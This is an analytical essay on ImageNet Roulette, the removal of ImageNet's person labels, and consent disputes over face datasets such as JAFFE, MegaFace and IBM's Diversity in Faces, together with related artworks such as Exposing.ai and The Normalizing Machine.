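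The difference makes sense because Twitter's users had a suspicion to test, whereas Crawford and Paglen had already warned that their app "regularly returns racist, misogynistic and cruel results". The app's users mostly uploaded photos of themselves, so nobody could compare one person's result with another's. They also chose which results to post, and "rape suspect" makes a more striking tweet than "nonsmoker", so the tweets are a poor guide to how often the app gave insulting labels. The artist with the glasses came closest to running an experiment, and he showed that the same person could get completely different labels.

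Li and colleagues argue that such tweets matter anyway, because together they draw journalists' attention. That seems right here. Crawford was the second most prolific contributor, and her tweets ranked second for likes and retweets. The tweets amounted to a good publicity campaign with many volunteers, but they weren't much of an audit.

### Why deleting bad labels might not be enough

Crawford and Paglen (2019) published their reasoning in the same week, in *Excavating AI*. They find politics in all three layers of a training set: the overall scheme, the categories within it and the individual labelled pictures.

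ImageNet divided "adult body" into male and female but put "hermaphrodite" elsewhere, under bisexual, which was itself a subcategory of "sensualist". Its categories ranged from things anyone can point to, such as an apple, to moral judgments, and the dataset treated them all alike. It had separate categories for "assistant professor" and "associate professor", a distinction that a person's face doesn't show. The essay describes a picture of a pregnant woman asleep on a plane that ImageNet labelled "snob".

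Anyone who labels a picture "snob" must assume that snobs are a definite kind of person, with something in common that shows in photographs. Crawford and Paglen compare this to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces. They extend the argument to all labels, writing that there is no "neutral", "natural" or "apolitical" position from which to build training data, so changing its demographics or deleting offensive terms can't fix the problem.

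The argument about "snob" is hard to dispute, and the ImageNet team didn't try. The general claim is weaker than it sounds. The team defends the label "swimmer" as useful for safety monitoring. Somebody chose that label for a purpose, so it isn't neutral in Crawford and Paglen's sense, but a lifeguard can check it against the picture, and the person it describes would probably be glad of it. The fact that every list of labels reflects somebody's choices doesn't mean that all lists are equally bad, or that replacing a worse one with a better one achieves nothing.

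The essay is more convincing on how attempts to fix bias can go wrong. IBM built its dataset of a million Flickr faces to answer critics who had found that its software failed on darker skin. Its researchers decided that age, gender and skin colour weren't enough to measure diversity, so they added facial symmetry and skull shape. Nineteenth-century racial science had also measured skulls. The dataset still had only two values for gender. IBM set out to make its software fairer and ended up with more ways of sorting people, some with a worse history than the ones it started with. This one case doesn't show that every fix must end this way, but it does show that more balanced data can leave the categories unchanged or make them worse.

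Crawford and Paglen also dislike deletion because copies of a withdrawn dataset stay on other people's computers and models trained on it stay in use, while researchers can no longer examine it to trace a fault back to its source. Paglen told Barber he was surprised that so much of "a historically important database" had disappeared without anyone saying anything.

### The 1,000 labels that most models learned

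Barber's article mostly makes a different objection, that hardly anyone used the labels in question. When researchers mention ImageNet, they usually mean a subset of 1,000 labels from an annual contest that ended in 2017. Only three of those are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. A model trained only on these labels can't label anyone a slattern or a wrongdoer. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (Ridnik, Ben-Baruch and colleagues, 2021) confirms that developers trained models on the full ImageNet less often than on the subset.

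Face matching software does not need a label such as "offender", so Kima's result does not show how a police search would treat his face. The objection therefore refutes the most alarming reading of the app, which Ruiz and the *New York Times* both connected with police facial recognition.

However, when Luccioni and Crawford (2024) checked 65 models in a large public library of ready-trained vision software for *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, they found that 24 had been trained on the full 2011 version, with all its labels for people. These models don't necessarily insult anyone, because developers who adapt a network to a new task usually replace its last layer, which holds a separate set of numbers for each label, including "loser" and "snob." They keep the earlier layers, which were also trained using those labels. Whether this affects anyone later on is an open question, and ImageNet Roulette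 can't be used to answer it because the app kept the last layer.

The 1,000-label subset has a less visible problem, which is that people appear in pictures of other things. Luccioni and Crawford cite a count of 562,626 faces in 17% of the subset's pictures. More than 90% of the pictures labelled "military uniform" include a face, and Aljowaysir's Bedouin figures also got this label. A network can learn from such pictures to associate a certain kind of person with a certain object. Alexander Wong, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, gave Barber the example of a link that one research team had found between Black people and "basketball". He thinks widely used models are more likely to contain biases of this kind than biases from the labels for people.

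If he is right, Crawford and Paglen chose the labels that shocked people most, even though those labels affected people least. The public would have learned more about the software around them from an app that returned "basketball" for a Black user in a plain T-shirt, though probably fewer than 100,000 people an hour would have tried it.

### How the team sorted its labels

While Crawford and Paglen were preparing their app, Yang and colleagues were reviewing the same 2,832 labels in two rounds, each with different judges and questions.

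In the first round, 12 graduate students from four countries decided which labels were unsafe. A label could be "offensive" in any context, such as a slur or an obscenity, or "sensitive", meaning it could offend if applied wrongly. Sensitive labels included "orphan", "Zen Buddhist" and "separatist". The students didn't grade how bad a label was, and were told to flag it if they were unsure. They flagged 1,593 labels, or 56%, which covered 600,040 pictures. According to Ruiz, 438 were offensive and 1,155 sensitive.

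In the second round, workers on Mechanical Turk rated how easily each of the remaining 1,239 labels called up a mental image, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The researchers included 20 labels with obvious answers and discarded the ratings of workers who got them badly wrong. They averaged the other ratings and set the cutoff at 4. "Rock star" (4.86) and "cashier" (4.20) passed, while "bookworm" (3.77) and "hobbyist" (1.20) failed. This left only 158 labels, with 133,697 pictures.

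The workers' question is flawed because a person can have a vivid mental image of something that no photograph would reveal. "Daughter" got a perfect 5.0 and "sister" 4.6, presumably because many workers had one, but a picture of a woman doesn't show that she has a sibling. The scores also depended on how familiar the workers were with a word. "Peasant" scored 3.36, but "cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, scored only 1.70. Yang and colleagues point out both flaws. They add that a "safe" label is merely one that doesn't offend, and that it may still be impossible, useless or unethical to infer it from a photograph. They also question whether "bridegroom" should stay, because culture strongly shapes how people picture one. A classifier mistook grooms from Hyderabad for chain mail, which suggests that this concern was justified.

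The team also found that women, people with dark skin and people over 40 were underrepresented under most labels in the remaining pictures. About 90% of the pictures under "programmer" showed men, although roughly a fifth of American programmers are women. The researchers built a tool that removes pictures until the mix matches a target the user chooses. Yang told Sharlach that they didn't set the target themselves because the right balance differs from one part of the world to another.

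The team could find no neutral mix, so it left the choice to somebody else, which comes close to conceding Crawford and Paglen's point. The two sides were much closer than the press coverage suggested. Both thought that most of the labels should never have been attached to photographs, but they disagreed over whether a carefully reduced list was worth having.

### Whether the app got the pictures removed

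Ruiz reported in a headline that ImageNet would remove 600,000 images "after art project reveals its racist bias". Yalcinkaya (2019) explicitly credited the app with the removal in the title *Viral AI selfie app gets thousands of racist images pulled from internet*. Li and colleagues also state that the removal came about "as a result of the project", but Grba calls the claim "purely conjectural".

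The dates mostly favour Grba:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2018 | The ImageNet team starts its project on the labels for people |
| January 2019 | The team disables downloads of everything except the 1,000-label subset |
| 12 March 2019 | Earliest tweet about *ImageNet Roulette* in Li and colleagues' collection, from when it was only a gallery exhibit |
| August 2019 | The team submits its paper for peer review |
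| 12 September 2019 | Crawford and Paglen's exhibition *Training Humans* opens in Milan |
| 17 September 2019 | The team announces that it will remove 600,040 pictures |
| 18 September 2019 | Tweets about the app peak |
| 27 September 2019 | Crawford and Paglen take the app offline |
| 11 March 2021 | The team announces a new version without most of the labels for people |

The first two dates and the submission date come from the statement that Yang and colleagues posted on 17 September. They had an obvious interest in showing that they were first, but Crawford and Paglen confirm the most important part in their essay, which says that the pictures of people began to disappear from the website in January 2019. The team had therefore kept those pictures offline for eight months when the app went viral. Their plan was already in a paper under review in August, so it can't have been a response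 to tweets in September.

Grba also relies on the fact that the team's statement doesn't mention the app. That is weaker evidence, because institutions don't always name the critics who prompted them to act. The team also stresses in the statement that it had "initiated, conceptualized, and executed" the work "solely" by itself. Researchers rarely write this unless they expect somebody else to get the credit. The app was in the news the day the statement came out, for instance in Newcomb (2019), *ImageNet Roulette Highlights Bias in A.I. See For Yourself*, while the team's paper was still under review and not yet public. The publicity seems quite likely to have brought the announcement forward, though the only evidence for this is the timing.

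The critics may also have had some influence earlier. Crawford and Paglen had been studying training sets for two years, and they thank Olga Russakovsky, one of the five members of the ImageNet team, among the people with whom they had discussed these issues. These conversations could have helped start the team's project, or the project could have informed the essay. The acknowledgement doesn't show which, and it concerns the research behind the app, not the half a million selfies.

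Li and colleagues studied tweets, which can show how attention grew but not why a research group deleted something, and they support their statement with a single reference. The artists claimed less. On the app's page, they applauded the team for "taking the first step" and said that the app had inspired a public conversation. Sharlach similarly wrote, in an article for Princeton, where four of the team worked, that the app "brought increased attention to these concerns". That description is fair, since the removal was already under way when the app made many people care about it.

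The reports also misdescribed the 600,000 pictures the team was removing. Many were ordinary photographs filed under words such as "orphan", and nearly three quarters of the unsafe labels were classed only as "sensitive", so Yalcinkaya is wrong to call the pictures "racist images". Grba writes of 600,000 offensive "synsets", WordNet's term for its entries, but the team was counting pictures.

The eventual removal was larger. *An Update to the ImageNet Website and Dataset* (ImageNet, 2021) says that the new version leaves out 2,702 labels for people. The copy that Hugging Face hosts has 2,674 fewer labels than the 2011 version, which is exactly 2,832 minus 158, so the announcement's figure looks like a mistake. The number of pictures fell by 1,043,587, which is the 600,040 unsafe ones plus the 443,547 whose labels had failed the test of mental images. The team therefore deleted everything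 that its own study had advised against using, including many pictures that nobody had called offensive, such as those labelled "hobbyist".

### Old copies and open lists

Developers kept using the 2011 version after it was withdrawn. Of the 65 models that Luccioni and Crawford checked, 20 dated from after the release of the cleaned-up version, but only one had used it. They ask how developers were still getting the old one, since ImageNet's website no longer offered it. Some may have used file sharing. Academic Torrents hosts *ImageNet-21K-P dataset (processed from fall11_whole.tar)*, a 279-gigabyte download that somebody made from the 2011 files by dropping the labels with few pictures. A filter for size alone would have kept "gal" and "grandfather", the two largest categories of people with more than 1,600 pictures each, as well as any insult with enough pictures.

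Luccioni and Crawford also examined the cleaned-up version and found that much problematic material remained, both pictures and whole categories. Crawford had predicted that the cleanup would fail, which is a reason to read the finding with some care. But the finding is not surprising, because the team had said in advance that its "safe" labels weren't necessarily good ones.

Paglen writes in *ImageNet Roulette* that the app now exists only as an installation in museums and galleries. A new version for current software would need a different target, because vision-language models accept any label a user types and have no central list from which a team could delete "loser". If a user offers only "loser" and "snob", and the program turns its scores into percentages with the formula for closed label sets, the percentages for the two insults will add up to 100% for every face. This recreates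 *ImageNet Roulette* without ImageNet. To prevent it, a developer would have to block particular words or train the model to refuse such questions, and would have to decide which words to rule out, as the graduate students did.

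## Training Humans, Exposing.ai and consent

*ImageNet Roulette* was part of a larger project in which Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen exhibited the photographs used to train vision software. They criticised dataset builders partly for taking people's pictures without their knowledge. In 2020 Michael Lyons, who had helped make one of the datasets on show, accused the artists of doing the same. During the same period, Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace traced where the pictures in face datasets came from and who used them.

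### The shows in Milan and Paris

*Training Humans* ran at the Fondazione Prada's Osservatorio in Milan from 12 September 2019 to 24 February 2020. According to ShowOnShow's *Training Humans*, it was the first major photography exhibition about training images, and it began with pictures from a face recognition laboratory that the CIA founded in 1963. Paglen writes in *Training Humans*, a short account on his studio's website, that he and Crawford wanted to look at training images as "a kind of vernacular photography", a term for snapshots, passport photos and other pictures not made as art. Meer's *Training Humans* quotes Crawford's hope that visitors could "start to look back at these systems".

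Some of the pictures came from scraped datasets such as ImageNet, and others from datasets for which researchers took the photographs themselves. One of the latter was FERET, a collection of faces from 1993 to 1996. The US military's Counterdrug Technology Program paid for it, according to a caption in We Make Money Not Art's *Training Humans. How machines see and judge us*. Zérodeux's *Kate Crawford* describes FERET as the first large database meant to improve face recognition in general; developers had previously tested their programs on their own pictures, so nobody could compare the results. The Cohn-Kanade dataset (CK), from 2000, recorded facial expressions. More than a hundred of the faces on the wall came from JAFFE, a set of facial expressions that Japanese women posed in 1996.

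A satellite show, *Making Faces*, followed in Paris in January 2020, timed for the opening of the haute couture shows. It was held at the restaurant Maxim's as part of Prada Mode, which Prada describes as a "travelling social club", with celebrity guests and two days of food by a Michelin-starred chef.

### What the sitters had agreed to

In *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, Lyons (2020) objects to both shows and to the essay that accompanied them. Lyons, a professor at Ritsumeikan University in Japan, made JAFFE with the psychologists Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba, so he was defending his own work, as he discloses at the start. He also discloses that he managed a team in a 1995 face recognition competition based on FERET and left the field soon afterwards because surveillance work made him uncomfortable. He reports no financial interest, says he had mostly liked Paglen's earlier art, and shares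 the artists' wish to see surveillance regulated. His involvement gives him a reason to be harsh, but it also means he knows first-hand, as the artists did not, what the women in JAFFE agreed to.

Under the terms of JAFFE, CK and FERET, researchers may use the pictures only for non-commercial scientific research. They may print a few in scholarly articles but may not pass the files on. Each user of CK and FERET must sign an application. JAFFE relied on an honour code for more than twenty years, and Lyons knew of no serious abuse in that time. The people in the pictures consented on these terms, so in Lyons's view Crawford and Paglen could not widen the terms by downloading the files and needed to ask those people.

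Nobody could have asked everyone in ImageNet's millions of scraped pictures for consent. But JAFFE shows only ten women, and the dataset lists the researchers who photographed them, so asking would have taken a few emails.

In August 2020, six months after the Milan show closed, Lyons noticed that visitors' and press photographers' pictures of the JAFFE wall had spread through Instagram, Twitter, news sites and YouTube. Getty Images was selling a photograph that clearly showed one of the women, by then a professional with a public profile. She was shocked and dismayed when Lyons told her. After several days of emails and intercontinental phone calls, he got Getty to take it down, but he could not undo the spread of the other pictures.

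This is a single documented case, and Lyons is the only source for it. It is plausible, though, because a show at a fashion event attracts photographers who sell pictures for a living. A volunteer in a psychology experiment can expect strangers to see her face in a laboratory, and perhaps in a journal, but she has no reason to expect pictures of it to be sold.

The artists' publicity made matters worse. A JAFFE face was the icon of the essay's website, so it appeared automatically when anyone shared the link on social media. Lyons reproduces a tweet, with the face of one of the JAFFE women attached, in which Crawford complains that training sets use private pictures without consent. The icon seems to have stayed up for more than 11 months and had changed by 30 August 2020, possibly at Lyons's request.

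### The case for the artists

According to Lyons, the foundation replied in a letter of 6 August 2020 that the exhibitions were non-commercial scientific research, which would put them within the terms. This claim has some merit for the Milan show, since the foundation is a non-profit and Fondazione Prada's *Training Humans Symposium* (2019) announces an afternoon of talks by academics from the University of Pennsylvania, MIT and Berkeley. But the museum sold a catalogue containing JAFFE pictures, and Yatzer's *Kate Crawford* lists a €10 entrance fee.

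Many non-commercial museums charge for entry and sell catalogues, so selling tickets doesn't by itself make an exhibition commercial. The claim that the use was "scientific research" is weaker. The terms allow a researcher to print a few faces in an article that reports results, but a wall of portraits doesn't report any. At Maxim's, neither the non-commercial claim nor the research claim is believable. Grba accepts Lyons's account of the consent problem and also objects to the choice of partner because of the fashion industry's record on labour and the environment.

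A better defence would be that terms like these let the makers of a dataset decide who may criticise it in public. If ImageNet's builders had been able to restrict its labels to approved scientists, nobody outside the field would have found out that they included "slattern". That is a good reason to break a dataset owner's terms, but not to go beyond what the people photographed consented to. The artists could have shown JAFFE's labels with the faces masked, as Lyons does when reproducing Crawford's tweet.

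In an interview that Lyons quotes, Crawford answered that anyone who saw their own face or one they knew could "choose to have it removed", a kind of control that people don't normally have over training sets. Lyons replies that consent has to come beforehand. The offer also helps only people who find out that their pictures are on display. The JAFFE volunteers came from the psychology department of Kyushu University in Japan and were unlikely to see the exhibition in Milan. It had already closed by the time Lyons heard about the pictures.

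### What JAFFE was made for

The essay *Excavating AI* uses JAFFE to show how to dissect a training set. It states that the dataset's purpose was "to help machine-learning systems recognize and label these emotions". In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, Lyons (2021) goes through the passage sentence by sentence and denies nearly all of it.

JAFFE began as a test of a theory about human vision. Each volunteer photographed herself through a half-reflective sheet of plastic, in which she could watch her own expression. The researchers asked for happiness, sadness, surprise, anger, disgust, fear and an expressionless face, three or four times each, but didn't say how these should look. Sixty Japanese women then rated all 213 pictures in the published set on a five-point scale for each of the six expressions. One happy picture, for example, averaged 4.87 for happiness and less than 1.4 for each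 of the others.

The team used these ratings to measure how similar any two faces looked to people. They then compared these measurements with similarity scores from a mathematical model of cells in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. The model's scores matched the observers' ratings more closely than a simple comparison of facial geometry did. The team did not train a classifier or claim to know what the women felt.

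The pictures became training data later. In 1997 the computer vision researcher Zhengyou Zhang heard Lyons talk about the project and suggested training a neural network to classify the expressions, and the two published the result together. Lyons and his colleagues also gave the pictures to other scientists, and so many of them used JAFFE to compare classifiers that by 2007 Lyons was publicly questioning the point of doing so. The essay is therefore wrong about why JAFFE was made, but it describes fairly well what many people had done with it by 2019.

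The ratings also contain evidence that would have helped Crawford and Paglen. Lyons reports how often the observers gave their highest rating to the expression that the volunteer had tried to pose:

| Expression requested | Pictures in which observers rated it highest |
|---|---|
| Happiness | 100% |
| Sadness | 97% |
| Surprise | 97% |
| Disgust | 90% |
| Anger | 80% |
| Fear | 25% |

The observers saw surprise, disgust or sadness in most of the fear pictures. The researchers expected this because earlier studies in Japan had found the same, and their method didn't depend on the names of the expressions. But the file names record the requested expression, so a programmer who uses them as correct labels will train a network to label faces "fear" when most observers saw something else.

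While working with Lyons, Zhang noticed that the network matched the requested expressions more often than the observers had. He wanted to announce that it recognised expressions better than people, but Lyons vetoed the claim. The network had been trained on the requested labels and on other pictures of the same women, while the observers had not been told which expressions the women were trying to pose. A high score on the fear pictures would have shown only that the network had learned to reproduce the labels in the file names.

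Culture also affects how people classify expressions. In a later study, 82% of Japanese participants but only 34% of Americans classified one of the anger pictures as anger. For one disgust picture, the figures were 66% and 18%. Crawford and Paglen argue that emotion labels are contested and that software treats them as facts. JAFFE's documentation includes numbers that support them, and the JAFFE researchers warn in its README file that the faces are "never pure expressions of one emotion". Crawford and Paglen nevertheless attributed to these researchers the assumptions that the researchers had warned against.

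Lyons makes a similar complaint about how the exhibition describes the psychologist Paul Ekman. Its website says Ekman claimed that human feeling "could be boiled down to six universal emotions". According to Lyons, Ekman proposed six facial expressions that people everywhere recognise, plus any number that vary between cultures. Lyons also thinks it wrong to call the theory discredited, since a survey found that most researchers in the field accepted some of its main points. That correction is fair, but specialists still dispute the theory, which makes it a poor basis for software that judges job applicants by their faces.

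### Which objections affect the argument about bias

The objections about consent, terms of use and Prada's money concern how the artists behaved. ImageNet's label "loser" is just as bad whoever exhibits the picture, with or without permission. But the artists' conduct does damage their standing to complain about other people's use of faces, because they had broken the rule they were asking for.

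The misreading of JAFFE does more harm to the argument, because the essay used JAFFE to demonstrate its method. Crawford and Paglen claim that one can infer the builders' values from a dataset's categories, but they attributed values to JAFFE's builders that the builders didn't hold. They could have corrected this by reading the documents that came with the pictures. The mistake doesn't undermine their criticisms of ImageNet, which rest on labels that anyone could look up and that the ImageNet team itself mostly withdrew. Their more general claims about what every training set assumes need more checking than Crawford and Paglen gave them.

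Lyons's complaint that Crawford and Paglen treated scraped and constructed datasets as one kind of thing is also relevant to bias, though he mostly uses it to talk about consent. Ten women from one Japanese psychology department are a sensible group for an experiment whose observers are also Japanese women, but far too narrow a sample for teaching software to read everybody's face. The bias enters when somebody reuses the same pictures for that second purpose. Inspecting the dataset alone can't reveal this, so one also has to find out who used it afterwards and for what.

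Crawford made a related mistake on the Netflix series *Connected*, where, according to Lyons, she attributed military origins and funding to the JAFFE research, a claim he calls groundless. She may have confused it with FERET, which was shown in the same exhibition and did have military funding. The production company, not Crawford, was at fault for broadcasting the JAFFE faces after Lyons refused permission.

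Lyons also doubts that better categories would solve the larger problem. Surveillance, he writes, "presupposes a bias that privileges the watcher over the watched", and correcting the labels would not change that. He is using "bias" in another sense, to mean an inequality of power, and his criticism goes further than the ImageNet team's and at least as far as the artists'.

Lyons complained in 2021 that Crawford and Paglen had republished the essay almost unchanged, in a publication for the Liverpool Biennial and in the academic journal *AI & Society*. The journal acted on part of his complaint and issued a correction in November 2021. According to a note on the article, the editor-in-chief removed one figure and replaced part of another "due to copyright and consent concerns". This vindicates Lyons about the pictures, but the note doesn't mention his objections to the text.

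### "It Began as a Military Experiment"

Paglen had worked with a constructed dataset before. *These were the 'Adams and Eves' of facial recognition technology* (Palumbo, 2026) describes how Paglen, looking through US government datasets, found the faces of thousands of government employees, which a Defense Department agency had used to develop face recognition in the 1990s. He made a series from them, *It Began as a Military Experiment* (2017). The sitters appear against a pale blue background, mostly looking to one side. Paglen ran each picture through an algorithm that finds the points a face recognition program measures, and marked those points with small white letters at the corners of the eyes, the edges of the nostrils and the bow of the lips.

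The series is on show again in Cincinnati, in a retrospective that runs from 1 October 2026 to 23 January 2027, according to FotoFocus' *Trevor Paglen*. The series is about where the technology came from, and the dated haircuts remind viewers that the sitters were particular people on a particular day at work. They vary in age, sex and skin colour, and the series doesn't show the software making a mistake.

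Palumbo writes that the pictures are in the public domain, which addresses copyright but not the question Lyons asked. The dataset sounds very much like FERET, which fits the decade and the funding, and FERET's terms limit it to non-commercial research. The work would be hard to defend as research, because it is a set of ten pigment prints and Photography Now's *2026 FotoFocus Biennial* credits galleries in San Francisco and New York alongside the artist. Employees may find it hard to refuse when their employer asks for a photograph, so even their original consent may be weaker than that of a student who volunteers for an experiment.

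### Tracing the pictures

For each face dataset in their project *MegaPixels*, Harvey and LaPlace reviewed the images, the stated intent and the funding, according to Ars Electronica's *MegaPixels*. To find out who had used the dataset, which the images alone don't show, they also looked up research papers that cited it and noted where the authors worked. They linked Brainwash, a Stanford dataset for detecting heads, to China's National University of Defense Technology this way. KIM, the Karlsruhe research group that hosted Harvey in 2020, reports on its page *Exposing.ai* that companies around the world had used a dataset meant only for non-commercial research and education to improve their face recognition.

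Tracing a dataset's use through citations is slower and duller than a viral app, but it produces better evidence because a reader can look up each citation and check the author's affiliation. A company that uses a dataset without publishing leaves no citation, so the method gives only a minimum number of users and makes those who publish most look worst.

*MegaPixels* was also an installation, which ran in various forms from 2017 to 2020. Harvey originally wanted visitors to use face recognition to search the datasets for their own faces, but this never worked properly. *FAQ*, a page on the website of the successor project, Exposing.ai, gives several reasons. Many of the pictures dated from 2004 to 2014, so the people in them had aged. A search also tends to find people who look similar, such as other people in glasses. The results get worse "the less white and less male you are", because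 the free software was trained on unbalanced datasets.

The page's further claim that face recognition can only ever show people who look alike is too strong. Grother's search among 12 million faces shows what leading software can do in 2026, but free software in 2020 was less capable.

Harvey and LaPlace launched Exposing.ai on 31 January 2021 with the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group. The user enters a Flickr username, a photo's address or a hashtag, and the site looks for an exact match in the datasets' records. It does not analyse faces, so Grba is mistaken in listing it among works about emotion analysis. At launch it covered twelve datasets, according to HOLO's *Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace’s New Online Tool* (2021). One of them, MegaFace, contained 3,311,471 Flickr photos, more than 15,000 for every picture in JAFFE. Asking people for consent is slow, which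 helps to explain why developers turned to scraping.

Exact matching avoids false matches, but a Flickr username identifies whoever uploaded the picture, who may not be the person in it. A wedding guest whose face ended up in MegaFace would need to know who had taken the photograph, or guess the hashtag. Exposing.ai is therefore a much more reliable way for photographers to find out what happened to their pictures than it is for the people in them.

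Exposing.ai also handles the pictures more carefully than *Training Humans* did. It keeps no copies and loads each photo from Flickr when somebody searches, so an owner who makes a photo private removes it from the site at once. The people in the photos still haven't consented, and anyone can search for another person's username. But the exposure is small, since the photos were already public on Flickr, and somebody can have it stopped without going to Milan or contacting a museum.

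### Withdrawn datasets and their copies

According to the project, owners terminated, deactivated or retracted at least five datasets in response to its research. Crawford and Paglen's notes cite a 2019 report that Microsoft, Duke University and Stanford had quietly deleted theirs. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million pictures, went offline in May 2019. The web page for the Oxford Town Centre dataset had disappeared by June 2020, and the University of Washington stopped distributing MegaFace that month.

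For most of these, the link to Harvey's research is plausible, since the *Financial Times* published a long feature on it in 2019 and the owners had left the datasets up until then. The University of Washington gave a different reason for taking down MegaFace, saying that the competition it was built for was over and that the platform was too much work to maintain. Harvey's research may still have influenced the decision, since institutions have reasons not to admit that a critic was right, but the university's explanation isn't evidence that it did.

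Two of the datasets that came under scrutiny in 2019 don't fit Lyons's division into scraped and constructed. Researchers at Duke recorded thousands of students with cameras on campus, and researchers at the University of Colorado in Colorado Springs secretly photographed students for a dataset called UnConstrained College Students. Both groups took the pictures themselves, as Lyons did, but not of sitters posing in a laboratory. Knowing that researchers took their own pictures therefore tells us little about whether the subjects agreed.

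Withdrawing the datasets limited their use less than the announcements suggested. For a time after Microsoft shut down the MS-Celeb-1M page, people could still download the pictures from Imperial College London's website. In August 2021 Kenny Peng and colleagues at Princeton University reported a more persistent problem with what they called derivative datasets. A researcher may crop a dataset's pictures, add new kinds of labels and publish the result under another name. Peng and colleagues found that several datasets derived from Duke's and from MegaFace were still available and in use after the originals were withdrawn. The owner of the original can't delete these, and a programmer who downloads one may never learn that the owner withdrew its source.

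Exposing.ai's *FAQ* says that nobody can remove a photograph from copies that already exist, so the people in the pictures have no complete remedy. An owner who accepts removal requests can only keep the photograph out of future copies. Even that can fail. The page quotes the creator of the Colorado dataset, who admitted that face recognition software wouldn't be able to find and remove all of a person's pictures. His offer to remove students' pictures depended on the same technology the pictures had been taken to improve.

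### A million faces to make recognition fairer

IBM's Diversity in Faces (2019) was a collection of a million Flickr faces with measurements of skull shape. It is the hardest of these cases because IBM built it to reduce bias but offered it to researchers without asking the people in the photographs.

The pictures carried Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse photographers' work. As Lyons points out, such a licence deals only with copyright. A photographer who licenses a picture of a stranger at a street party can't agree on her behalf to have her skull measured. NBC News, which reported on the dataset in 2019, set up a form that told people whether it included their Flickr username. Like Exposing.ai, the form helped photographers rather than the people in their pictures. Lyons compares IBM's promise to remove pictures on request with Crawford's offer in Milan, since in both cases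 people first had to discover that somebody had taken their picture.

Gender Shades would also break a strict version of his rule, because a parliament's licence to reuse its members' portraits doesn't establish the members' consent, just as a Flickr user's licence doesn't establish the consent of the people photographed. Buolamwini and Gebru's use is easier to defend, though only by degree, because the sitters had chosen public office, their official portraits were meant for the public, and the audit used them to test companies' products rather than to build one.

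A company that fixes uneven accuracy by scraping photos needs extra pictures of the people its software serves worst. These people may benefit from a more accurate product, but police may also use it to search for them, and nobody has asked them which they expect. The company could instead pay a varied group of people to be photographed, though this costs more and takes longer. IBM was under less time pressure than it seemed, because by August 2018, months before it released Diversity in Faces, it had halved its classifier's error rate for darker-skinned women.

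## Artworks that rate faces for normality and character

Nineteenth-century scientists measured skulls to judge people's characters. Some developers now claim that software can judge character from a photograph. Three installations imitate such software and rate visitors' faces. *The Normalizing Machine* bases its ratings on other visitors' judgments, and *Biometric Mirror* uses strangers' opinions of photographs. The artist Sebastian Schmieg made up the categories for *Decisive Mirror*.

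### Choosing the more normal face

*The Normalizing Machine* (2018), by Mushon Zer-Aviv, Dan Stavy and Eran Weissenstern, collects pictures of visitors and their opinions of one another. According to *The Normalizing Machine (Classifying Social Normalcy)*, a research project's description of the work, a camera photographs each visitor, who then picks the more normal-looking person in each of five pairs. The pairs show earlier visitors, except the last, which includes the current visitor. Visitors can't answer "neither", so they must choose from fixed options, like a classifier with a closed label set.

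According to Grba, the software uses these choices to keep updating a composite image of the normal face, and adds each visitor's portrait to the collection. On a second wall, it cuts the visitor's face into eyes, nose and mouth and matches the pieces to historical categories once used to define race and criminal tendencies.

An earlier version, described in Shual's *Turing Normalizing Machine* (2012), showed each participant a video line-up of four people. The work is named after the computing pioneer Alan Turing. British police arrested him in 1952 for homosexual activity, and he accepted hormone treatment to avoid prison.

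Because everyone who judges also joins the line-up, the composite depends on who visits as well as on what they think. Let $p$ be the share of a group in the collection, and $q$ the chance that a visitor picks the member of that group from a mixed pair. The group's share of the faces picked as normal is then

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)q$$

If 80% of visitors are under 40 and age has no influence on their choices, 80% of the faces they pick will still belong to people under 40, and the composite will look young. If visitors choose the younger person in 70% of pairs that mix the two age groups, the share rises only to 86%. Someone looking at the composite can't separate the effect of visitors' prejudice from the effect of who attended.

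The effect would be much larger if only the people picked as normal went into the next line-up. If the line-up began evenly split between two groups and visitors preferred one group in 60% of mixed pairs, that group would make up 55% of the line-up after one round, 60% after two and 89% after ten. *The Normalizing Machine* keeps everyone's portrait, so it doesn't work this way. An employer who trains hiring software on the people it has already hired comes closer to this kind of selection.

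In *Images and Bias*, Zer-Aviv is referring to this kind of system when he calls normalisation through data a self-fulfilling prophecy. He thinks learning software is conservative by design because it can only predict that past patterns will repeat. This fairly describes hiring software that selects its own future examples, but the installation's composite can't fulfil itself because nobody acts on it.

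### Bertillon and Galton

The installation borrows its appearance from the work of Alphonse Bertillon, a police officer in nineteenth-century Paris. Zer-Aviv recounts that newcomers were pouring into the city and officers no longer knew the people they arrested. Police stations had started photographing them, but the pictures piled up and nobody could find the one they needed. Bertillon had every prisoner photographed from the front and the side, which was the origin of the mugshot, and recorded body measurements on a card with the photographs. He also drew up a table of types of noses, ears, eyes and mouths, called the "speaking portrait", which let police identify someone they had arrested before even if he refused to give his name. Fingerprints replaced this manual face matching within a few years.

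The English statistician Francis Galton, who founded the eugenics movement, visited Bertillon's laboratory in 1893 and admired the system. He wanted to predict behaviour from faces, which is now called face analysis. Galton photographed several people on one plate, each at low exposure, to blend them into a single face. He made such composites of army officers, criminals and the mentally ill.

Bertillon disagreed with the Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso that faces revealed criminals, saying he had seen too wide a range of faces pass through his laboratory. He argued that a man with an eye defect wasn't born a criminal, but that his poor eyesight might have left him little choice of work. A facial feature can therefore correlate with how someone's life turns out without revealing anything about their character.

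Zer-Aviv, Stavy and Weissenstern (2018) acknowledge in their statement about *The Normalizing Machine* that Bertillon never meant to criminalise the face, and that eugenicists and Nazis later used his system to do so. They also say the work automates his speaking portraits. That is true of the second wall, but the composite of normality uses Galton's method and serves Galton's purpose.

In a later online version, people take a selfie and swipe to choose the more normal of two noses, mouths, eyes or faces. They receive a normality score on a copy of Bertillon's arrest card and a place on a map of all the participants. Zer-Aviv reports that the map always has two main clusters, one male and one female, with smaller clusters at the edges for children and for dark-skinned, Asian, elderly and bearded people. He presents the map as showing how algorithms collect and amplify discrimination.

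The clusters are poor evidence of prejudice. A face analysis program places similar faces near each other, while the participants' opinions affect only the thickness of the frame around each face. The clusters would look the same if everybody had swiped at random. Finding prejudice would require comparing the average frame thickness between clusters, and Zer-Aviv doesn't report this.

### Strangers' opinions as personality scores

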